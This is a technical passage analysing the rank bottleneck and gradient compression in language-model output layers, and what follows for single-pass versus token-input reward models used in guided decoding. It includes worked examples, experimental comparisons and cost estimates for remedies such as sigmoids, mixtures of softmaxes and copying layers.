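To see whether the compression slows training, Godey and Artzi trained eight language models of about 2 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens of educational web text. All had a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and differed only in the output layer, which was a product of two matrices with an inner width $D$. The logits therefore had rank at most $D$. The table gives each model's average score on six multiple-choice benchmarks at the end of training.

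| $D$ | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (%) | 42.0 | 45.2 | 46.3 | 49.1 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 50.5 | 50.8 |

The widest model needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the narrowest had after all 11 billion. Most of the improvement in benchmark scores comes at small widths. Increasing the width from 32 to 512 adds 7.2 points, and increasing it from 512 to 4,096 adds another 1.6.

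A smaller $D$ compresses the gradient more, but it also reduces the set of logits that the model can represent. The model with $D = 32$ might therefore have stayed behind even with perfect training, and the sixteenfold figure mixes the two effects. Limited representation is a less likely explanation for the largest $D$, since Izzo's rank-2,560 table fitted next-token frequencies better than trained Pythia models did. A cleaner experiment would keep the full output layer when computing the logits and compress only the gradient, so that all the models could represent the same logits.

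### A language that repeats one symbol

Godey and Artzi's second experiment uses an artificial language, SpamLang, that the test model is wide enough to represent. Each text in SpamLang is a single randomly chosen symbol repeated to the end. The circle construction described earlier can represent the language in two dimensions for any vocabulary, and the test model had a width of 576 and 106 million parameters, not counting embeddings.

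With small vocabularies, the model learned to repeat its starting symbol at most of the learning rates tried. The model became more sensitive to the learning rate as the vocabulary grew, and at the largest size, 131,072 symbols, no tested rate worked. In sampled texts, the model repeated the symbol correctly with a vocabulary of 16,384, but with larger vocabularies it often did so for only a few steps before switching to something else.

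These runs are good evidence that a model can fail to learn what it could easily represent, but weaker evidence about the cause. Each run used 5,000 batches of 128 texts, or 640,000 texts. With 1,024 symbols, each symbol fills about 625 texts, and with 131,072, each fills about five. Godey and Artzi point out that even in the latter case each symbol occurs about 300 times, but these occurrences are concentrated in those few texts. The runs with larger vocabularies therefore had both a more compressed gradient and fewer independent examples of each symbol.

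Some of the models used the same embeddings for input and output, but this made little difference. That is evidence against a simple shortage of examples, because a model with shared embeddings could learn a general rule, to output whatever symbol came in, and apply it to symbols it has rarely seen. Giving every symbol the same number of texts at each vocabulary size would show whether a shortage of examples is the cause.

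Godey and Artzi tried three remedies: pushing the output matrix towards orthogonality, penalising updates that depart from the full gradient, and sending errors back through a different matrix. All three slowed training. A more complicated output layer doesn't remove the compression either, because a hidden state of $d$ numbers always receives a gradient of $d$ numbers.

### What carries over to reward models

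How far these results apply to reward models depends on the loss. What follows is reasoning from the formulas, with no experiment behind it.

Troshin and colleagues train RAD-Q with a squared loss on one observed token per position. Write $a_u = w + We(u)$, so that the score of token $u$ is $\langle h(x), a_u\rangle$. If the observed token is $v$ with label $y$ and weight $\lambda$, the hidden state receives

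$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h(x)} = 2\lambda\,\big(\hat r(v|x) - y\big)\, a_v .$$

Only one token has an error to backpropagate, and that error is preserved in full as the multiplier of $a_v$. The other 50,256 tokens have no error because the data contain no reward for them at this position, so the dense gradient that Godey and Artzi analyse doesn't arise.

Their measure would still give a loss of about 99% for a typical token. The hidden state can't raise the score of $v$ without changing other scores, and the measure counts all of those changes as lost gradient. RAD-Q's squared loss doesn't include them. They can still matter in decoding, because a label for one word shifts the rewards of every word whose vector $a_u$ points in a similar direction. The penalty on random tokens, which applies to one extra token per position, limits this a little.

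Distillation would come closer to the dense case if the student learned the teacher's scores for many tokens at once. Troshin and colleagues' student learns only the observed token's score at each position, so its gradient is as sparse as in label training. With $m$ tokens, the hidden state's gradient is a sum of $m$ vectors, weighted in proportion to the errors. If the vectors are linearly independent, which is possible for up to 768 tokens, the gradient is zero only when every error is zero. Training on the scores of 20 or 40 candidates would therefore give a nonzero gradient whenever any of those scores was wrong. With more than 768 tokens, some combinations of nonzero errors give a zero gradient.

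Learning can be very slow even when nothing cancels completely. Take two tokens whose vectors both have length 2 and lie 0.05 apart, as those of "7" and "8" might. If both scores are too low by the same amount, the two contributions reinforce each other. If one is too low and the other too high, they nearly cancel. For plain gradient descent on the hidden state, the ratio of the two learning speeds is

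$$\frac{\lVert a_7 + a_8\rVert^2}{\lVert a_7 - a_8\rVert^2} \approx \frac{4^2}{0.05^2} = 6{,}400 .$$

The model would correct the error shared by the two scores 6,400 times faster than the error in their difference, and steering depends only on the difference. Adaptive optimisers and training of the earlier layers would change this ratio, but the model would probably still correct the shared error first. The baseline may increase the ratio, because a large $w$ lengthens the sum of the vectors without changing their difference.

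The dense analysis applies more directly to reward models that learn through a softmax. DExperts and GeDi train as language models, and GenARM's rewards are log probabilities, so changing one token's reward involves the logits of the whole vocabulary. A token-input model has no vocabulary-sized output layer, and its earlier layers can separate "7" from "8" before the output layer.

### Value Augmented Sampling and rare tokens

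Han and colleagues found it hard to train a single-pass model and chose the token-input form for their method, Value Augmented Sampling. They compared the two on a summarisation task, using a reward for summaries that contain only content from the source article. They reached the same conclusions with two other rewards, one for covering the main ideas and one for conciseness.

Their first single-pass model was Llama 2 7B with a new linear output layer, which gave one score for each of 32,000 tokens. At a width of 4,096, that layer has 131 million weights, 4,096 for each token. Training hardly ever updates the weights for a token that is rare in the training texts, so that token's score can be almost arbitrary. The token-input model avoids this problem because all tokens share one set of output weights and are inputs to a network already pretrained on them.

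The training method, temporal-difference learning, can spread such errors. It trains each prediction partly on the model's own estimate of the value of a later state. Han and colleagues tried two ways of computing that estimate from a single-pass model:

1. Average the scores of all tokens, weighted by the language model's probabilities.
2. Use only the score of the token that actually comes next in the text.

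The average is the exact formula, but the second method worked much better. Han and colleagues suspect that the average includes bad scores for rare tokens, whereas the tokens in the text are usually likely ones.

Two further changes fit this explanation. Restricting decoding to the most likely tokens helped a lot. Results varied little up to about 2,000 candidates and got worse beyond that. Splitting the score into a value and an advantage, as in the dueling networks described earlier, also helped. The advantages start at zero, so a token with few updates keeps roughly the baseline score. Training the two parts with separate objectives gave the best single-pass results, but the token-input model still did better.

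None of these changes raises the rank limit. If both parts are linear in the same hidden state, the dueling version still has rank at most 4,096. Since the model improved under the same limit, at least part of the original shortfall must have come from learning. The remaining gap could come from learning or from the rank limit, though a width of 4,096 is ample for the 20 candidates that Han and colleagues used in their main summarisation comparison.

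RAD-Q is less exposed to this problem than their first model because it has no separately trained weights for each token, only the shared $w$ and $W$ and the frozen pretrained embeddings. This may help explain why Troshin and colleagues found little difference between the two designs while Han and colleagues found a clear one, though the training objectives and tasks also differ.

### A comparison on mathematics problems

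Zhou and colleagues made a newer comparison in 2025, steering Llama models towards correct solutions to mathematics problems. Both reward models start from Llama 3.2 1B. The single-pass version keeps the usual output layer, and the token-input version replaces it with a layer that returns one number. For each training question, the language model generated 16 solutions, and the reward models learned to predict whether the final answer would be correct.

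The table shows the percentage of validation problems solved in one attempt after one round of training. The steered models were Llama 3 8B for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and Llama 3.1 8B for MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Token-input | 82.3 | 67.4 |
| Single-pass | 81.4 | 66.4 |
| Token-input, squared loss | 81.4 | 65.4 |
| Token-input, one prefix per solution | 80.5 | 64.5 |

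The token-input design is ahead by about one point on both the GSM8K and MATH validation sets. Replacing its cross-entropy loss with a squared loss lowers the score by at least as much, as does training on a single prefix of each solution rather than on that prefix and all later ones. Each validation set is a tenth of the original training set, or roughly 750 problems, so one point is seven or eight problems. The standard error of each score is about 1.4 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on MATH. The difference between the designs could easily be due to chance, although it has the same sign on both sets.

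Zhou and colleagues suggest that the token-input model does better, despite having slightly fewer parameters, because it uses more computation on each token. They didn't test this or vary the rank.

The rank limit doesn't even apply strictly to their single-pass model. It predicts a probability of success $p$ for each token, and decoding adds

$$\log\!\big(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\eta}\big)$$

to the token's logit, with $\eta = 0.1$ by default. If $p$ comes from a linear output through the usual sigmoid function, the linear outputs have rank at most 2,048. The formula then bends every entry separately, which can raise the rank of the final rewards, as it does in GeDi.

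Neither Han and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues separate the effect of rank from that of optimisation, because switching designs also changes the number of parameters, the computation per token and the path of the gradient. RAD-Q would allow a more direct test. One could replace $W$ with the product of a $768 \times r$ and an $r \times 768$ matrix, much as Godey and Artzi narrowed their output layers, and train the model at several values of $r$. One could also reduce a fully trained $W$ to rank $r$ by keeping only its $r$ largest singular values. If the reduced model steers well and a model trained at the same $r$ steers badly, rank $r$ is sufficient and the problem lies in training.

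## Ways past the rank limit and their cost

A single-pass model's rewards form the product $HA$, so one can raise the rank limit either by giving $H$ more columns or by computing the scores as something more than a product. As Troshin and colleagues point out, researchers have studied such remedies thoroughly for language models, and most of the evidence comes from that work.

### A wider hidden state

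Widening the network raises the rank limit, to 4,096 for a width of 4,096, but every layer then needs more computation. Removing the limit for GPT-2's vocabulary would take a width of about 50,000, which would give the output layer alone 2.5 billion weights. Yang and colleagues reject this remedy for language models because so many weights easily lead to overfitting. They also note that widths beyond several hundred didn't help the carefully tuned models of 2017, though those were small recurrent networks and modern models are routinely wider.

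It is much cheaper to widen only the final hidden state, by adding one layer

$$h'(x) = \phi(U h(x)),$$

where $U$ is a $4{,}096 \times 768$ matrix and $\phi$ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry. Without $\phi$, the new scores would be $\langle U h(x), a'(v)\rangle = \langle h(x), U^\top a'(v)\rangle$, and the limit would still be 768. With it, the limit is 4,096. The wider vector contains no information that $h(x)$ lacks, but that doesn't matter. In the parity example, ten bits describe any context and the rank is 1,024.

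The token vectors must change as well. If they are a linear function of GPT-2's frozen embeddings, the product still has $E$, with its 768 rows, as a factor, so the rank limit does not change. Training a new vector of 4,096 numbers for every token would require 206 million weights. Alternatively, a second nonlinear layer could compute the vectors from the frozen embeddings, which would need to be done only once after training.

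### Trainable output embeddings

If reward training could change the output embeddings, it could choose the rows of $A$, and the model could store an arbitrary list of forbidden words exactly, which RAD-Q can't do. The rank limit would stay the same, because $A$ would still have only 768 rows. GPT-2 uses the same embeddings to read tokens and to score them, so the reward model would need a separate copy for its output, with 38.6 million weights. Decoding would take no extra computation.

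The risk is poor scores for rare tokens, as in Han and colleagues' first single-pass reward model.

Troshin and colleagues tested a more complex token term, an MLP (a small network with one hidden layer). The dimensions they print don't match the order of the factors in their formula, but they do match if one reads it from left to right with $h(x)$ as a row:

$$\sigma\big(h(x)^\top W E\, W_2\big)\, W_1 ,$$

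where $W_2$ is $|V| \times d$ and $W_1$ is $d \times |V|$. The model first computes a linear score for each of the 50,257 tokens, then compresses them to 768 numbers, applies the nonlinear function $\sigma$ and expands the result to 50,257 scores again. $W_1$ has 768 rows, so the token terms still have rank at most 768. The baseline can add one more, which cancels in the softmax.

This variant performed about as well as the linear one on 1,000 toxicity prompts, and Troshin and colleagues recommend the simpler model. Since both have the same rank limit, the result doesn't show whether a higher rank would help. It is more informative about the effect of freezing the embeddings, because on this reading $W_1$ is a fully trainable output layer, and training its rows freely brought no visible benefit.

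### A sigmoid on every score

A nonlinear function applied to each finished score can raise the rank without a wider hidden state. The name table shows how much difference this can make. The reward for first name $i$ with last name $j$ is 1 if $j = i$ and 0 if $j < i$, and pairs with $j > i$ never occur. Consider the matrix

$$M_{ij} = c\left(j - i + \tfrac12\right) = c\left(\tfrac12 - i\right) + c\,j .$$

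It is the sum of a part that depends only on the row and a part that depends only on the column, so it has rank 2. Correct pairs have the value $c/2$, and observed wrong pairs have $-c/2$ or less. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns these into numbers near 1 and near 0. With four names and $c = 10$,

$$\sigma(M) \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.993&1.000&1.000&1.000\\0.007&0.993&1.000&1.000\\0.000&0.007&0.993&1.000\\0.000&0.000&0.007&0.993\end{pmatrix}.$$

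With 1,024 names and the same $c$, the mean squared error over the observed pairs is about $1.7\times10^{-7}$. All predictions stay between 0 and 1, even for unseen pairs, whereas the rank-1 fit without a sigmoid predicted values up to $10^{2046}$.

The rank of $\sigma(M)$ is 1,024 for any positive $c$. One can write its entries as

$$\sigma(M_{ij}) = \frac{e^{cj}}{e^{cj} + e^{c(i - 1/2)}} .$$

Apart from the factor $e^{cj}$ for each column, this is a Cauchy matrix, a table of the form $1/(x_i + y_j)$. Such a matrix is invertible when all the $x_i$ and $y_j$ are positive, no two $x_i$ are equal, and no two $y_j$ are equal. A hidden state of two numbers can therefore produce a reward matrix of full rank.

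In RAD-Q's terms, $c(\frac12 - i)$ is the baseline and $c\,j$ is the token term, which is the same for every first name. The sigmoid keeps the baseline from cancelling, so the baseline determines which last names score near 0 and which near 1. Without it, the model would steer every first name towards the same last names. The fit still gives nearly full reward to every last name later in the list, because the data contain no evidence against those pairs.

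For rewards of 0 and 1, a sigmoid in effect replaces the rank with the sign rank. If a matrix $M$ is positive wherever the reward is 1 and negative wherever it is 0, then $\sigma(cM)$ approaches the rewards as $c$ grows. Conversely, any sigmoid model whose errors are all below 0.5 must have the right signs before the sigmoid. With 1,024 contexts and 1,024 tokens, the rule that permits one token per context has rank 1,024, but a sigmoid model with trainable embeddings needs a width of only 3 to represent it. Random rewards for GPT-2's whole vocabulary would still need a width above 3,141. Averaged labels such as 0.82 are harder to match exactly because the model needs the right log odds, not just the right sign.

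Troshin and colleagues trained a version of RAD-Q with such a sigmoid, but they did so to compare loss functions. This version uses cross-entropy instead of squared error and applies the sigmoid to its rewards in both training and decoding. On 1,000 toxicity prompts, it had a slightly worse trade-off between toxicity and fluency than the squared-error version. The change of loss alone could explain this, since the loss also made a difference in Zhou and colleagues' token-input model, although there cross-entropy did better. A higher rank also had little room to help, because a matrix of rank 767 already fits the toxicity labels almost perfectly. A fairer test would train RAD-Q on the name table with and without the sigmoid, using the same loss.

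### Learning the function

Other functions can replace the sigmoid. *Sigsoftmax* (2018) applies the fixed function $2z - \log(1+e^z)$, which adds no parameters, to every logit of a language model, and it outperformed the ordinary softmax. The function's slope falls gradually from 2 for very negative logits to 1 for very positive ones.

In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities*, Ganea, Gelly and colleagues (2019) let the network learn the function during training. They require it to be increasing, so that the logits keep their order, and prove that this requirement does not lower the achievable rank. If applying some function to the entries of a matrix raises its rank to $K$ or more, some continuous and strictly increasing function does too.

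They also cite a bound on how far simple powers can raise the rank. Raising every entry of a rank-$d$ matrix to the power $p$ gives a rank of at most

$$\binom{d+p-1}{p} .$$

For $d = 2$ and $p = 2$ the limit is 3, because $(a_1b_1 + a_2b_2)^2$ expands into three products. For $d = 768$ and $p = 3$ it is about 76 million, so even cubing the scores removes any practical limit for a vocabulary of 50,257. Some matrices never reach full rank, whatever function is applied. For example, if two tokens have identical embeddings, their columns remain identical.

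In language modelling, the learned functions gave lower perplexity than both the plain softmax and *Sigsoftmax*, with very little extra time or memory. Ganea and colleagues tested them on synthetic data and language models, not on rewards. Among reward models, GeDi and the single-pass model of Zhou and colleagues also apply a nonlinear function to each score, but the function is fixed and serves another purpose.

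A model with a high rank still can't produce every set of rewards. The function adds only a few adjustable numbers to $HA$, and it can't change which tokens score higher than others within a context. In the film example with a width of 2, no increasing function could make "great" and "awful" both score above "fine" and "dull".

### Mixing several output layers

Yang and colleagues proposed a remedy that can change the order, the mixture of softmaxes. The network computes $K$ different hidden states for the same context, turns each one into a full probability distribution and averages the distributions with weights that depend on the context:

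$$p(v|x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x)\, \frac{e^{\langle h_k(x), e(v)\rangle}}{\sum_u e^{\langle h_k(x), e(u)\rangle}} .$$

The logarithm of such a sum isn't a product of two thin matrices, so the width no longer limits the rank. One hidden state can favour "king" and another "woman", so neither has to favour both. Chang and McCallum had a similar motive in 2022. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* explains that they generalised the parallelogram of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" to other small sets of words, for which a single hidden state can't produce some distributions with several peaks.

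On Penn Treebank, a standard test of language models at the time, the mixture reached a perplexity of 54.4 with 22 million parameters. The same kind of network with a single softmax had reached 57.3 with 24 million, so the gain didn't come from a larger model. Higher rank may explain only part of it, since a mixture also assumes, plausibly, that the next word depends on a discrete choice, such as the topic.

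The averaging has to come after the exponential. Yang and colleagues also tried averaging the hidden states or logits first, and point out that this leaves the limit in place:

$$\sum_k \pi_k(x)\langle h_k(x), e(v)\rangle = \Big\langle \sum_k \pi_k(x) h_k(x),\; e(v)\Big\rangle .$$

Reward scores are usually linear, with no exponential to mix, so averaging $K$ reward heads that share their embeddings is equivalent to using one head with a single hidden state of $d$ numbers, and the rank limit does not rise. If every head has its own embeddings, the limit rises to at most $Kd$, much as it does for the two models in DExperts. If each head's scores pass through a sigmoid before averaging, $d$ no longer limits the rank.

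Ganea and colleagues describe the mixture of softmaxes as needing several orders of magnitude more computing resources than an ordinary output layer. Guided decoding would avoid much of this, because a language model has to normalise each of its $K$ distributions over the whole vocabulary, while a reward model that averages sigmoids needs only the scores of the 20 candidates.

### Combining context and token in a small layer

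Another way to escape the product is to feed the hidden state and the token embedding into a small network together:

$$\hat r(v|x) = \sum_{m} q_m\, \phi\big(\langle u_m, h(x)\rangle + \langle u'_m, e(v)\rangle\big) .$$

The sigmoid fit to the name table has this form with a single term. Several terms can do more, including changes of order that no increasing function can make. Let $\phi$ replace negative numbers by zero, and use the film words' embeddings, (1, 1) for "great", (1, 0) for "fine", (0, 1) for "dull" and (0, 0) for "awful". Writing $s(v)$ for the sum of a word's two coordinates, take

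$$\hat r(v|x) = \phi\big(s(v) - 1 + t(x)\big) + \phi\big(1 - s(v) + t(x)\big) .$$

In contexts with $t(x) = 0$, "great" and "awful" score 1 while "fine" and "dull" score 0. In contexts with $t(x) = -1$, all four score 0. The model can thus give strong words, positive or negative, higher scores in some contexts and score all four words equally in others, although the embeddings are frozen and have only two dimensions.

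This layer also takes little computation. The program computes the inner products with $e(v)$ once after training and those with $h(x)$ once per step. For each term and candidate, it then does only an addition, a call to $\phi$ and a multiplication.

### Reading the candidates

A token-input model processes the context and the candidate together in all its layers, but it needs a pass through the network for every candidate.

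Scoring candidates in two stages would reduce the number of passes. In RAD, the language model proposes 20 candidates and the reward model scores them. A single-pass reward model could first select perhaps four of the 20, and the token-input model would then run on those four only. The single-pass model would only have to keep the good tokens on the shortlist, not get the final ranking right. Its typical weakness is failing to distinguish tokens with nearly the same embeddings. If "7" and "8" are such a pair, it will give both about the same score, so both will usually make the shortlist or miss it together. A good token that misses the shortlist is lost, unless the program keeps the single-pass scores for the tokens it doesn't rescore.

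RAD-Q might be able to both shortlist tokens and rescore them. Its baseline for the context $x \oplus v$ is roughly an estimate of the final reward after adding $v$, which is also what RAD-V predicts. The program could therefore append each shortlisted token, run the network and use $\langle h(x \oplus v), w\rangle$ as the token's score. These scores have no rank limit because each entry has its own hidden state. However, the baseline would need to be accurate, and RAD-Q's training fits only the sum of the baseline and the token term.

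The table gives rough estimates of the computation needed for one decoding step with 20 candidates and a reward model the size of GPT-2 Small. One pass through that network takes about 85 million multiplications.

| Design | Rank limit | Multiplications per step (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| RAD-Q, with frozen or trainable embeddings | 768 | 86 |
| Sigmoid or learned function on each score | not set by the width | 86 |
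| Small joint layer with 768 terms | not set by the width | 86 |
| Final hidden state widened to 4,096 | 4,096 | 88 |
| Average of ten sigmoid heads | not set by the width | 91 |
| Two stages, separate networks, four tokens rescored | not set by the width for those four | 430 |
| Token-input model | not set by the width | 1,700 |

Raising the rank limit therefore takes little extra computation. The token-input model's twentyfold increase in computation comes from running all its layers on each candidate, which lets it work out what a word means in its context before scoring it. If a single-pass model did worse than RAD-V on some task, it would be worth first trying one of the changes that raise the rank limit with little extra computation. If the gap remained, rank would probably not be the cause.

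### Output layers from 2026

Two recent designs show how difficult it is to attribute an improvement to rank. Both are for language models, not reward models.

In MultiHashFormer, Xue and colleagues give every token a signature of several numbers, which the model predicts one after another instead of choosing directly among all tokens. The main configuration uses four numbers, each with 16,384 possible values. A token's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its numbers. With 3 billion parameters, the model beat a standard model on all ten tasks. On LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 37.3%. Each result comes from a single training run, and the gains weren't consistent at 100 million parameters.

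Xue and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to a higher rank limit. Their formula puts it at 8,192 for this configuration, four times the width of 2,048. But their description of the network implies a much lower one. The hidden state for each number in the signature equals the previous hidden state plus a correction, and every correction passes through a layer of only 64 numbers. With three corrections, the logits depend linearly on just

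$$2{,}048 + 3 \times 64 = 2{,}240$$

numbers per context, so their rank can't exceed 2,240. That is only 9% above the limit of the standard model. The improvement is real, but it probably has another cause, such as the way tokens share parameters.

The second design also aims to reduce the compression of gradients in the output layer, which Godey and Artzi (2026) argue remains with mixtures and learned functions. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, they therefore add a second output layer that chooses among positions in the text so far and copies the token there. This layer compares the current hidden state with the hidden states at those positions, sums the probabilities of positions that hold the same token, and mixes the result with the ordinary prediction. The vectors on the token side now change with the context, so there is no fixed matrix $A$. This relaxes the rank limit only for tokens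 that have already appeared, but about 60% of the tokens in their training text had appeared earlier in the same context.

The extra layer adds about 3% to the computation of a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose by 0.4 to 0.9 points, depending on the type of attention, and the models reached ordinary models' final loss 1.25 to 2 times as fast. On the language that repeats one symbol, the new models succeeded at every vocabulary size up to about 512,000 symbols, where an ordinary model reached only 34% accuracy. The copying layer also did better than the scheme in *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word*, which scores words from the context with a separate projection of the final hidden state.

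The copying layer did not improve models that read single bytes, whose vocabulary of 257 is smaller than their width, so the benefit does seem to depend on a narrow output layer. But when Godey and Artzi blocked the gradient from the copying layer to the rest of the network, most of the benefit disappeared, even though the model could still express the same predictions. The better training signal apparently mattered more than the higher rank.

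A reward model trained on one observed token at a time doesn't have the same gradient problem, so it might gain less. But copying would suit some high-rank rewards very well. If each of 1,000 confidential files begins with its own list of permitted names, a reward model could check whether a candidate name appears in that list, instead of having to fit 1,000 unrelated lists into one hidden state of 768 numbers.
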